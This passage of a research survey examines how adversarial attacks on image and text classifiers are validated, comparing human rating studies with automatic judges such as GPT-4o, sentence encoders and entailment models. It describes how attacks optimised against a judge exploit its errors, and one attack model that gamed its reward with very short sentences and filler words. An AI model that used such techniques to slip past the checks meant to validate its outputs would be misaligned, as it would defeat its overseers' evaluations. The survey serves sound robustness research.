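3. The average rating stays within a tolerance Δ of the average for original images: |E[R_H(x′)] − E[R_H(x)]| ≤ Δ.

The first condition is label preservation, stated so that a survey can measure it. The third compares attacked images with the collection that the originals came from, so an attack on old, grainy photographs only has to look as real as other old, grainy photographs. The researchers call this imperceptibility, but people rate each image without its original beside it, so the condition is closer to testing whether an image looks real than whether people notice a change.

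The third condition makes this definition narrower than the ordinary idea of an adversarial example. If a car misreads a stop sign because of a sticker, the image meets the first two conditions but fails the third, though the car's error is just as serious. Song and colleagues proposed a broader definition in 2018, and *AdvSPADE* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2019) adopted it. Their definition needs no original image. It covers any realistic image that people and the model label differently, including images generated from scratch, which *SCOOTER* leaves out.

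### Six attacks and 346 participants

*SCOOTER* ran a separate online experiment for each of six attacks, with 346 participants in all. Each person first had to read five colour-blindness plates correctly and then pick out the modified image in at least five of six pairs. Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension test, 5 failed later attention checks and 16 dropped out for other reasons, which left 74.

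In the main part, each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 attacked images, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six more images were attention checks. Three were badly corrupted photographs, and three had written instructions to choose a particular answer. The study excluded anyone who failed two or more checks.

All the attacks targeted a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at an L-infinity cap of 4/255. Faint pixel noise seldom fools such a model, so an attack has to change the image more, which makes the test demanding. The originals were 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the model classified correctly and confidently. The researchers chose photographs with only one ImageNet object, since otherwise an attack could appear to succeed by switching the model from one correct label to another.

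To test whether an attack is imperceptible, *SCOOTER* starts by assuming that the average ratings of real and attacked images differ by more than 0.2 points. An attack passes only if the data rule out a difference that large in either direction, at the 5% level. An ordinary significance test would be a poor way to show imperceptibility because it starts by assuming that the two groups are equal, so a study too small to detect any difference would seem to support the attacker.

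They based the figure of 0.2 on how much the ratings vary by chance. From each of the first three experiments, they drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants. In the most variable experiment, the groups' average rating of real photographs ranged from 0.748 to 1.114. The standard deviation across groups was at most 0.04, so they chose 50 participants for each later experiment. Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues had planned for 690 participants per attack in *How Real Is Real?* (2024), an outline of the project. Each random group was drawn from only 61 to 74 people, so the groups overlap heavily and the true uncertainty is probably about twice what the standard deviation suggests, which is still small compared with the differences the study found.

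In the results table, the gap is the average for real photographs minus the average for attacked images. The last row is a seventh attack that the researchers added later. It works without access to the target model.

| Attack | Type | Attack success (%) | Attacked images | Real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shift | Colour | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
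| cAdv (Bhattad and colleagues) | Colour | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP (Zhang, Zhang and Wischik) | Diffusion | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | Transfer | 3.6 | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 |

All the attacks failed the test, and even the smallest gap between the scores for real and attacked images is five times the permitted 0.2. These gaps are a better basis for comparing attacks than the scores for attacked images alone, because people judge images relative to the others they see. Participants in the AdvPP and ACA experiments rated the real photographs lower than participants in the other four experiments did, and they took about 23 minutes rather than 18 or 19. They evidently found it harder to tell which images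 were real.

An attack's success rate against the model does not show how real its images look. Natural Color Fool succeeded most often and had the largest gap. AdvPP had the smallest gap of the original six, but it fooled the model on only 241 photographs. People rated only these successes, which may have needed little change. An attack with a low success rate can therefore look subtler than it would if it had succeeded on every image.

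The participants also knew to look for modifications, because the recruitment notice read "How good are you at detecting modified images?" and the instructions listed unnatural colours and unusually sharp edges as signs of modification. Someone scrolling past the same pictures would surely miss more of the edits. The study is good evidence that these attacks don't deceive people who are looking for edits, although several of the original papers had claimed that they do.

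The study doesn't show whether the labels survived, because nobody asked the participants what the images showed. It tested the third condition of its definition and assumed the first held. An image rated −2 may still have an obvious label, as the striped horse does, or it may have lost its label. In one example, Natural Color Fool adds a strong, unrealistic red to a photograph from the ImageNet class "green lizard", and a rating of how modified the picture looks can't show whether that class still fits.

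ACA raises more serious doubts. It searches a diffusion model's latent space within a budget of 0.1, yet *SCOOTER* describes the results as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals and usually show the main object abstractly. Of the ACA images that people rated, 53% also fooled all four of the other classifiers tested. The classifiers may share a weakness, or the images may no longer show their original class. Asking the raters about the label would have helped to decide between these explanations.

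### Earlier checks of the label

In several 2019 studies, researchers did ask people what the images showed. In *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) attacked classifiers by changing two kinds of input to the image generator StyleGAN. Style inputs can alter colours, camera angle or furniture, while noise inputs affect only fine detail. Three online workers labelled each of 4,800 attacked images from a list of options. Their majority answer matched the original label for 99.2% of the images (98.7% for style changes and 99.7% for noise changes).

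The images came from ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, plus cars and cats, and few edits would make anyone confuse these categories. The same paper attacked a classifier that labels faces as male or female, but did not check those labels with people. Poursaeed and colleagues noticed that some of the edits had removed men's beards or made women's faces more masculine. Because the attack changed features that people use to judge whether a face is male or female, the face labels needed checking more than the others did.

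Shen and colleagues attacked models that label every pixel of a street scene or a room, which made the task harder to check. Workers saw an attacked image beside a map of labels and said whether the two matched, because outlining every object would have taken too long. Half the maps were deliberately wrong. The majority vote of three workers was right 94.4% of the time for street scenes and 98.0% for a more varied collection.

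Including wrong maps is a good feature of this design, since a worker who always says "yes" scores only 50%. But the wrong maps also inflate the overall figure. If workers rejected every wrong map, 94.4% overall means they accepted only 88.8% of the correct ones. The test is also much coarser than the labels, because a map could look right as a whole even if a pedestrian had disappeared from the image. For a car, that might be the most important change.

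In *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks*, Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019) gave ten people 50 images from each of three datasets and asked three yes-or-no questions: whether the attacked images were semantically sound, whether they were similar to the originals "perceptually or in meaning", and whether they contained visual cues that would support the model's wrong answer. For handwritten digits and faces, the answers to all three questions were 100% favourable.

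Participants don't have to name the class in any of these questions, and the second one merges appearance with content. The third is useful because it asks directly about signs of the new class. When the same people judged digits that PGD had altered to fool a robust network, only 42.7% of their answers reported no such signs. This fits Tramèr and colleagues' finding that the usual budget for handwritten digits is large enough to change which digit people read.

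### How wording and choices raise agreement

A study can get very different figures from the same images depending on what people may answer. Suppose 70% of people recognise the original class in an attacked image and the rest guess. If they have to name the object without help, about 70% will give the original label. With a list of 12 labels, 2.5% more will reach it by luck. With only two labels, the figure rises to 85%. We can remove the effect of guessing among n equally likely options with

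k = (a − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

where a is the measured agreement and k the share who really recognised the class. But this works only if people guess evenly. An unclear shape beside a list that includes "bedroom" will probably attract more than its share of "bedroom" answers.

Showing people the original image makes the task even easier, because they only have to match the object, not recognise it. How strict the match must be then depends on the instructions. Zhang and colleagues ran a user study for their concept-based attack, which generates new pictures of a specific subject, such as one particular corgi. They asked five annotators whether two images showed the "same item", and told them to answer "yes" if the overall shapes were approximately alike and to ignore added or missing accessories. These instructions are sensible for a backpack that has lost a strap, but they would also let annotators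 accept a different dog of about the same build as the corgi.

A better approach is to ask each question separately and let people say that they don't know. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) have raters judge label preservation and realism separately, with "Unsure" as a possible answer. Their method starts from random noise and adjusts a control network attached to a diffusion model until the generated picture makes the tested system fail. There is no original photograph, so raters can't judge whether they notice a change. An "Unsure" option will usually lower the reported agreement, since some of those answers would otherwise have been lucky guesses.

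Weissl and colleagues also measure how well the raters agree with one another, using Fleiss' kappa. If A is the share of rater pairs that agree and Aₑ the share that would agree by chance, given how common each answer is, then

κ = (A − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between raters, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa can be misleading when nearly all answers are the same. If 95% of all answers are "label kept", chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. Raters who agree 93% of the time then get a kappa of only 0.26, even though the label may be clear on most images. It is best to report raw agreement as well.

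### What a majority vote hides

Most of these studies combine three answers into one, and this raises the score. If three raters are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 80% this is 51.2% + 38.4%, or about 90%. We can also use the formula to estimate individual workers' accuracy from a reported result. Poursaeed and colleagues report 99.2%, which we would expect if each worker were right about 95% of the time. The 94.4% for street scenes corresponds to about 86%.

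Majority voting is no more accurate than a single rater if everyone makes the same errors. Suppose 80% of the images are clear to everyone and the other 20% mislead everyone. Each rater is then right 80% of the time, and so is the majority, however many people vote. Attacked images are likely to be somewhat like this, since a change that makes one person see a different class will probably affect others too.

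Majority voting also hides minority answers. If 35% of people see a new class in an image, a panel of three will still return the original label 72% of the time, and a large panel almost always will. Voting is a reasonable way to choose one label per image, but it overstates how clearly the original label survived. Researchers can avoid this by publishing the individual answers alongside the majority result.

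A study with an even number of raters per image needs a rule for ties. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), two of the 364 participants assessed each generated image that had fooled a model. Each survey also included an obvious image to catch inattentive participants. Two raters who are each independently right 80% of the time will both be right on 64% of images, both wrong on 4% and split on 32%. The reported share of preserved labels could then be anything from 64% to 96%, depending on how the researchers treat the splits.

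### Disputed images and classes that few people know

*SCOOTER* defines the human label as the most common answer, which works badly on images that divide people. Suppose 95% of people call the original image a wolf, but after the attack only 55% do and 45% say "husky". The label counts as unchanged, even though the share of people who say "wolf" has fallen by 40 percentage points. If the original was already split 55 to 45, a tiny edit could change the label by making the second answer more common. A study can handle both cases by reporting the share of people who give each label before and after the attack, and by counting disputed images separately. Tramèr and colleagues did something similar when they required 70% of viewers to agree on a new label.

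A survey can't show whether an attack preserved the true class if participants can't recognize that class. ImageNet has separate classes for the Norfolk terrier and the Norwich terrier, which most people can't tell apart. Participants will say yes when asked whether an edited Norfolk terrier is still a Norfolk terrier, but they would say the same about a Norwich terrier. If they have to pick the breed from a list instead, they will do badly even on unedited photographs.

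The same difficulty can arise with real edits. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to decide which details of a photograph can change without affecting its label, and a diffusion model to make the edit. In one example, it turns a yellow bird blue or red. Human evaluators found that 99.7% of a sample of 300 edited ImageNet images had kept their label. But ImageNet has separate classes for the goldfinch, which is yellow, and the indigo bunting, which is blue, so a rater who doesn't know the species can easily miss a change of class.

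When ordinary people can't tell the classes apart, a study can recruit people who can, such as birdwatchers or radiologists. Or it can merge classes until ordinary people can distinguish them, and then judge the model by the merged classes too. Poursaeed and colleagues did this when they tested a certified ImageNet classifier on their car and cat images, counting any of the relevant ImageNet classes as correct. If people have confirmed only that an image shows a cat, the test can't count the wrong breed as an error.

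### Why unedited images belong in the study

People also disagree with the official label on some unattacked images. *SCOOTER* built its photo set from 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using revised labels to remove those with no ImageNet object or with several. This left 39,394, so about a fifth of the images had no single correct label. Human error adds to the disagreement. In Shapira and colleagues' face-matching study, people rejected about 15% of the genuine pairs before any edit.

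Attacks that use a generator need a second baseline of generated images that have not been attacked. Poursaeed and colleagues included one in their test of realism but not in their label test. Workers called 70.8% of the style-attacked images real, compared with 74.7% of the unattacked StyleGAN images, so the attack itself accounts for about 4 of the 29 percentage points by which the attacked images fell short of 100%.

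With the right control images, researchers can correct for the raters' errors. Let s be the share of unedited images to which raters give the official label. Let q be the share of images from other classes that they wrongly accept, which a study can measure with deliberate mismatches like those of Shen and colleagues. If v is the true share of attacked images that kept their class, the raters will accept a share

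a = s·v + q·(1 − v), so that v = (a − q) / (s − q)

If raters accept 95% of unedited images, 5% of mismatches and 80% of attacked images, then v is 0.75 / 0.90, or about 83%. The correction assumes that raters are as reliable on attacked images as on the controls. They are probably less reliable, particularly when the attack has left the object half changed, so the result is a rough estimate.

### How many images a study needs

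Finding no label changes in a small sample is weak evidence that they are rare. If the true rate of label changes is f, the chance of seeing none in n images is (1 − f)ⁿ. With 50 images and f = 6%, this chance is about 4.5%, so a study that finds no label changes in 50 images has a 95% upper confidence limit on f of just under 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% requires 299 images with no label changes.

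Adding raters doesn't help with this. Dia and colleagues collected ten opinions on each of 50 digits, which makes 500 answers per question. The extra opinions make each digit's label more certain, but they contain no information about digits outside the sample. Collins and colleagues showed people 60 of their NatADiff images, so their study has the same limit. Baresi and colleagues used 300 images, which allows a tighter estimate of the failure rate. They found one failure, so the true rate could be up to about 1.6%.

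These limits apply only to images like the ones in the sample. A random sample of images from one attack, run at one budget against one model, can't support a claim about a larger budget or a more robust model.

### Counting only the valid attacks

Suppose an attack fools a model on 700 of 1,000 images. People check a sample of the 700 and find that 80% kept their label. Then about 700 × 0.8 = 560 attacks count as successes, and the corrected success rate is 56% instead of 70%. The adjustment for rater error described above raises the share that kept their label to about 83%, and the corrected success rate to about 58%.

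Song and colleagues had already computed their success rates from crowd workers' votes in 2018, as Dia and colleagues point out. *DiffGAN* (2024), which generates images on which two networks disagree, applies the correction to a sample. Three experts judged the images in random order without knowing which of two methods had made them, and an image counted as valid if at least two experts accepted it. The researchers then multiplied the valid share by the number of images the method generates in an average run. They also resampled the judgements many times to estimate how uncertain the share was.

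That uncertainty is often large. If the 80% comes from 100 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 87%, so the number of valid attacks is roughly 500 to 610. Disputed images widen the range further. If people clearly keep the old label on 80% of the successes, clearly choose a new one on 10% and disagree on the rest, the valid total is between 560 and 630.

The images that human evaluators check must be sampled from the successful attacks. An edit that really changes the class is very likely to change a good model's answer, so invalid images tend to be concentrated among the successes. Suppose 30 of 1,000 edits change the class, and the model gives a new answer for all 30 and makes real errors on another 70. Then 97% of all the edits are valid, but only 70% of the 100 apparent errors are. Baresi and colleagues report a difference of this kind. In their study, 99.7% of the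 edited images kept their label, but evaluators judged only 82.7% of those the model misclassified to be valid.

Researchers must also decide how to count the 140 invalid successes in the first example. Counting them as failed attacks gives a success rate of 560 out of 1,000, or 56%, which measures how often the attacker achieves a valid result. Dropping them gives 560 out of 860, or 65%, which is closer to how often the model fails on images that kept their class. Measuring that failure rate would also require checking the 300 images that did not fool the model. If 30 of those had changed class, they would be invariance failures, and dropping them too would raise the rate to 560 out of 830, or 67%.

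The correction can reverse the ranking of two attacks. An attack that fools the model 700 times and keeps the true label in 80% of those cases has 560 valid successes, while a gentler attack that fools it 600 times and keeps the label in 95% of them has 570.

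## Can an automatic judge replace the human check?

An attack needs an automatic check during its search, because people can't look at every candidate image. Automatic checks are also much cheaper. *SCOOTER* puts the cost of one of its human studies at about £215 ($293). It would cost at most $4.90 to have every image from one attack rated by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images.

### The stand-ins in use

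The simplest substitute for a human check is to assume that the edit has not changed the true label. Wang and Cullina do this in *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, where the attack repeatedly adds noise to a photograph and uses a diffusion model to remove it. They count an edit as successful if the classifier's top answer differs from the photograph's original label. They also report LPIPS and FID (which compares the statistics of two collections of images), but neither score identifies what a particular image shows.

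If there is no original photograph, the label can come from the text prompt, as it does in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A picture generated from a prompt for a goldfinch is labelled "goldfinch". This works only if the generator follows the prompt, and an attack can change the classifier's output by making the generator draw something else. Hu and colleagues note that when an attack optimises through all the generation steps, it is hard to tell whether the result fools the classifier or the generator. To limit the problem, they generate an unattacked picture from the same intermediate point and cap the L2 distance between it and the attacked picture. Whether the label is correct then depends on whether the cap is tight enough, as with any latent budget.

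Other automatic judges examine the finished image. A second classifier can label it, and the attack counts as valid if that label matches the original label. CLIP can do this too, by picking the class whose caption is closest to the image. The check is weaker if the image only has to score above a fixed threshold for its original caption, because an attack that turns a goldfinch into an indigo bunting may produce an image that still passes for "a photo of a goldfinch" while matching the bunting caption better. A vision-language model can answer a question about what the image shows, with or without the original for comparison.

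### The circularity argument

There is a general objection to all these judges.

1. To check every attack correctly, a judge must know the true class of every image the budget allows.
2. A program that knows this is a classifier that no attack within the budget can fool. It is the robust classifier the field is trying to build, and it could replace the victim, the model under attack.
3. Without such a classifier, the judge will be wrong about some attacked images.
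4. Attacks select images that mislead neural networks. If the judge is a network trained on similar data, it will tend to be wrong about the same images as the victim.

Tramèr and colleagues proved a version of the first two steps for distances by showing that a perfectly aligned distance would solve the classification task.

The judge's errors can distort a robustness score in either direction. If a perturbed picture of a burger still shows a burger but the victim and the judge both answer "banana", the judge discards a real adversarial example and the victim looks more robust than it is. If the perturbation has turned the burger into a banana and only the judge still answers "burger", the victim's correct answer counts as an error. If both still answer "burger", the victim's invariance failure goes undetected.

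The NatADiff results suggest how large the effect can be. People seldom rejected the true class of the NatADiff images, but a typical classifier that the attack had not used would have discarded about half of them if it had been the judge, mostly wrongly. Researchers could not have predicted this from its high accuracy on ordinary photographs.

### Advantages a judge can have

The second step of the argument is open to challenge, because a judge can work under conditions that a deployed classifier cannot. It may take a minute per image and run on hardware too large for a car. It may also receive the original image, and the attacker may have no access to the judge. A reliable judge could therefore exist even if no robust classifier were fast enough to deploy.

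Making the judge larger and giving it more time helps only if this removes the errors it shares with the victim. The totals in Bartoldson and colleagues' study of attacked CIFAR-10 thumbnails allow a rough check. People gave the original label to about 64% of the 2,629 images that had fooled the model, and GPT-4 gave it to about 44%. The raters had accepted 1,902 of those images as valid, and using GPT-4 as the only judge would have discarded at least 39% of these valid images. The thumbnails are tiny and GPT-4 is an old model, so a current one would probably do better, but GPT-4 was still much less reliable than people despite being far larger than the victim.

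A judge that sees the original image only has to decide whether the edit changed the object's class, which is easier than identifying the object from the edited image alone. This gives it an advantage over a deployed classifier, which never sees the original, but the advantage doesn't extend to images generated from scratch, which have no original. If most edits preserve the class, a judge that always answers "same class" will score well, so a test of the judge needs deliberate mismatches, as a test of human raters does.

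An automatic judge is easier to exploit if it runs during the attack's search, because the attack keeps whatever the judge accepts and so also searches for the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of edits that change the class. If an attack tries 48 such edits and the errors are independent, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or 91%. If the judge checks only one finished image, the chance stays at 5%, apart from any errors it shares with the victim model. A public judge gradually loses this protection, because researchers will keep developing the attacks that do well on it.

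### GPT-4o as a first screen

*SCOOTER* tested GPT-4o as a judge on attacks that did not target it. GPT-4o saw one image at a time, without the original, and rated how real it looked. It used the human participants' scale from −2 to +2 and followed instructions based on theirs. The test covered all the real photographs from the human study and the 6,924 images with which the six attacks had fooled the classifier. The last column shows the share of attacked images that GPT-4o rated below zero.

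| Attack | GPT-4o's average rating | Flagged as modified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shift | −0.91 | 89.1 |
| cAdv | −1.41 | 90.2 |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.50 | 94.7 |
| DiffAttack | −1.51 | 88.7 |
| AdvPP | 0.50 | 29.5 |
| ACA | −0.63 | 61.4 |

GPT-4o gave 95.8% of the real photographs a positive rating, so it did not flag images indiscriminately. It flagged about nine in ten images from four of the six attacks, and it ranked all six in much the same order as people did (rank correlation 0.77). It did worst on AdvPP, which people also found hardest to spot, but people's ratings still leaned towards "modified" while GPT-4o's leaned towards "real". A screen like this can quickly reject a crude attack, but a good score from it is weak evidence that the attack would fool people.

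Standard image-quality scores did worse. Their combined ranking put Natural Color Fool first, although people found its changes the most obvious. *SCOOTER* also tested 15 scores that compare an attacked image with its original. Even the best, TOPIQ, rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with human ratings of individual images.

As in the human study, nobody asked what the images showed, so the test does not measure label preservation. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its failure on AdvPP is a poor guide to what newer models can do. To test whether a newer model can judge labels, researchers would have to compare its answers with human labels on attacked images, separately for each kind of attack.

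A judge that is too unreliable to replace human labelling can still reduce how much of it is needed. Suppose the judge accepts 700 of 1,000 attacked images and rejects 300. People then check 100 from each group and find that 90% of the accepted images and 40% of the rejected ones kept their class. This gives an estimate of 630 + 120 = 750 valid images, which is about as precise as an estimate from checking 285 images chosen at random from the full set. Using the judge only to group the images therefore saves 85 human checks.

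### Similarity thresholds for text

Text research has relied on automatic judges for years because text has no pixel norm. Replacing one word with another has no natural size, and a cap on the number of changed letters would still let an attacker insert "not". Many attacks therefore use a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector. The attacker may use any rewording whose vector has a cosine similarity of at least c with the original's. If the vectors have length 1, this is a cap on the distance between them:

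‖e(x) − e(x′)‖₂ ≤ √(2 − 2c)

A threshold of 0.8 is thus a distance cap of about 0.63, and a threshold of 0.98 is a cap of 0.2. The effect of either cap depends on the encoder, just as the effect of an LPIPS cap depends on the network behind it.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such thresholds preserve meaning. It studied TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which swap words for supposed synonyms until the classifier's output changes. In one film review, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling". People rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The averages were 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below 4, which stood for "agree".

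Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set new thresholds for TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, and set the minimum between whole sentences at 0.98. They also added a grammar checker. The table shows the results on three collections of reviews.

| Reviews | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) |
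|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB films | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 |

Most of TextFooler's success had depended on loose thresholds. Some of the attacks that stricter thresholds ruled out were probably valid, though, because a reworded negative review can change slightly in meaning and still be negative. The word threshold mattered most. Removing it raised success on the short reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the sentence threshold raised it to 28.7%. A similarity score for a whole sentence evidently misses many bad single-word swaps.

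TextFooler had also looked stronger than GeneticAttack because its judge was more lenient. Its developers had reported a higher success rate, but when Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same thresholds, GeneticAttack's did slightly better, with success rates of 12.0% against 10.6% at the strict setting and 95.0% against 91.1% at the loose one.

Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) used human ratings to check whether attacked texts kept their label. Their collection, *TCAB*, holds 1.5 million successful attacks by twelve methods, some of which check sentence or word embeddings. Five workers rated each of 5,581 attacked texts for sentiment or abusiveness, and the label counted as kept if the median rating still matched it. Overall, 67.6% of the texts kept their label, but the share was about 81% for abusive comments and only 48% to 52% for the three sentiment datasets. One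 attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic" and counted as a success because the classifier then answered "positive", which was arguably right. Sentiment often depends on a single adjective, while an abusive comment probably stays abusive after one word changes. A similarity threshold that is safe for one task may therefore be much too loose for another.

*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) added a judge specifically to protect the label: an entailment model, which estimates whether one sentence contradicts another. Every attack had to keep the probability of a contradiction below 0.2 and the sentence similarity at 0.8 or above. In a small human check on financial news, only 59% of the outputs of the paper's own attack kept their label, compared with 50% for the most successful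 rival attack. Both the entailment and similarity judges compared the outputs with the original sentences, but this was not enough to make them reliable.

The same check included a paraphrasing model that had not been trained to fool the classifier. All of its sampled outputs kept their label, although it succeeded only about an eighth as often as the trained version. The sample was small, but it suggests that the judges worked on ordinary paraphrases and failed once an attack was optimised against them. Roth and colleagues saw this kind of failure during training. Their model earned rewards by writing very short sentences, or by adding words such as "nonetheless" at the start or end, until they banned both.

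A contradiction check also misses edits that change the correct class without contradicting the original text. One of their datasets sorts questions by the kind of answer they need. A rival attack changed "How" to "When" in a question about getting information on electric vehicles, and the classifier's prediction changed from "description" to "number". The dataset counts dates as "number", so the new prediction was probably correct.

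### How far a target can move within a proxy's budget

In these text attacks, one model measures the budget and another is under attack. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) call them the proxy and the target. In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, they calculate how far an attacker can move the target's vector with a rewording that moves the proxy's vector by at most η.

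Text changes in discrete steps, so they approximate small rewordings by a continuous list of numbers u, which says how far the sentence has moved in each of several directions of paraphrase. For small u, the proxy's vector moves by about J_P u and the target's by about J_M u, where J_P and J_M are matrices of derivatives. With B = J_PᵀJ_P and A = J_MᵀJ_M, the attacker's problem is to

maximise uᵀAu subject to uᵀBu ≤ η²

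The first expression is the squared movement of the target's vector and the second is that of the proxy's. The maximum is η²λ, where λ is the largest number for which some non-zero u satisfies

Au = λBu

The generalised eigenvalue λ is the largest squared shift in the target that the attacker can cause per unit of squared shift in the proxy. The target can therefore shift by at most η√λ.

For a two-dimensional example, suppose a unit step in direction 1 moves the proxy's vector by 1 and the target's by 2. A unit step in direction 2 moves the proxy's vector by 0.1 and the target's by 1. If the two directions don't interact, A has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and B has 1 and 0.01. The ratios are 4/1 = 4 and 1/0.01 = 100, so λ is 100.

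With a budget of η = 0.1, the attacker can take a step of 0.1 in direction 1, which moves the target by 0.2. In direction 2, the same budget allows a step of 1, which moves the target by 1, equal to η√λ. Mixing the directions does not help. For example, a step of 0.06 in direction 1 and 0.8 in direction 2 uses the whole budget and moves the target by about 0.81. The target is half as sensitive to direction 2 as to direction 1, but direction 2 is the better attack because the proxy barely responds to it. If the proxy did not respond at all, λ would be infinite and the budget would not limit that direction.

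A large shift does not always change the classifier's answer, because the vector may move parallel to the decision boundary. If w is the direction of length 1 that leads straight across the boundary, the attacker can move at most η√Σ towards it, where

Σ = wᵀJ_M B⁻¹J_Mᵀw

This is at most η√λ. In the example, a boundary 0.5 away is out of reach if w matches direction 1, where the limit is 0.2, but within reach if w matches direction 2, where the limit is 1.

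Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on FinBERT, which classifies the sentiment of financial news, with a Sentence-BERT encoder as the proxy. When they estimated the directions from real paraphrases, λ was typically about 30 times Σ, so the worst shift mostly did not lead towards FinBERT's boundary. The formula ranked sentences well by how easily a paraphrase could flip FinBERT's answer. Given one sentence that a paraphrase could flip within the median budget and one that it could not, the formula ordered them correctly 91% of the time. But it set the required budgets too low. It predicted that about 97% of sentences could be flipped at the largest budgets, while trying every available paraphrase within the budget flipped about 39%. The gap arises partly because the formula holds only for small changes, and partly because the few dozen paraphrases per sentence rarely went in the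 most dangerous direction.

The analysis measures meaning by the proxy's distance, so it does not show whether the flipped sentences kept their true class. The same mathematics can describe a judge's mistakes if A stands for how people's reading changes and B for how the judge's vector changes. A large λ then means that the meaning can change a lot within the judge's budget. Nobody can compute A for people, but such changes could lie along the flat directions that Kettunen and colleagues found in LPIPS.

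In the example, a second judge helps if its weakness differs from the first judge's. With the opposite weakness, its output changes by 0.1 per unit step in direction 1 and by 1 per unit step in direction 2. If a change has to stay within a budget of 0.1 for both judges, the largest possible shift then falls from 1 to about 0.22. If the second judge has the same weakness as the first, the largest shift is still 1.
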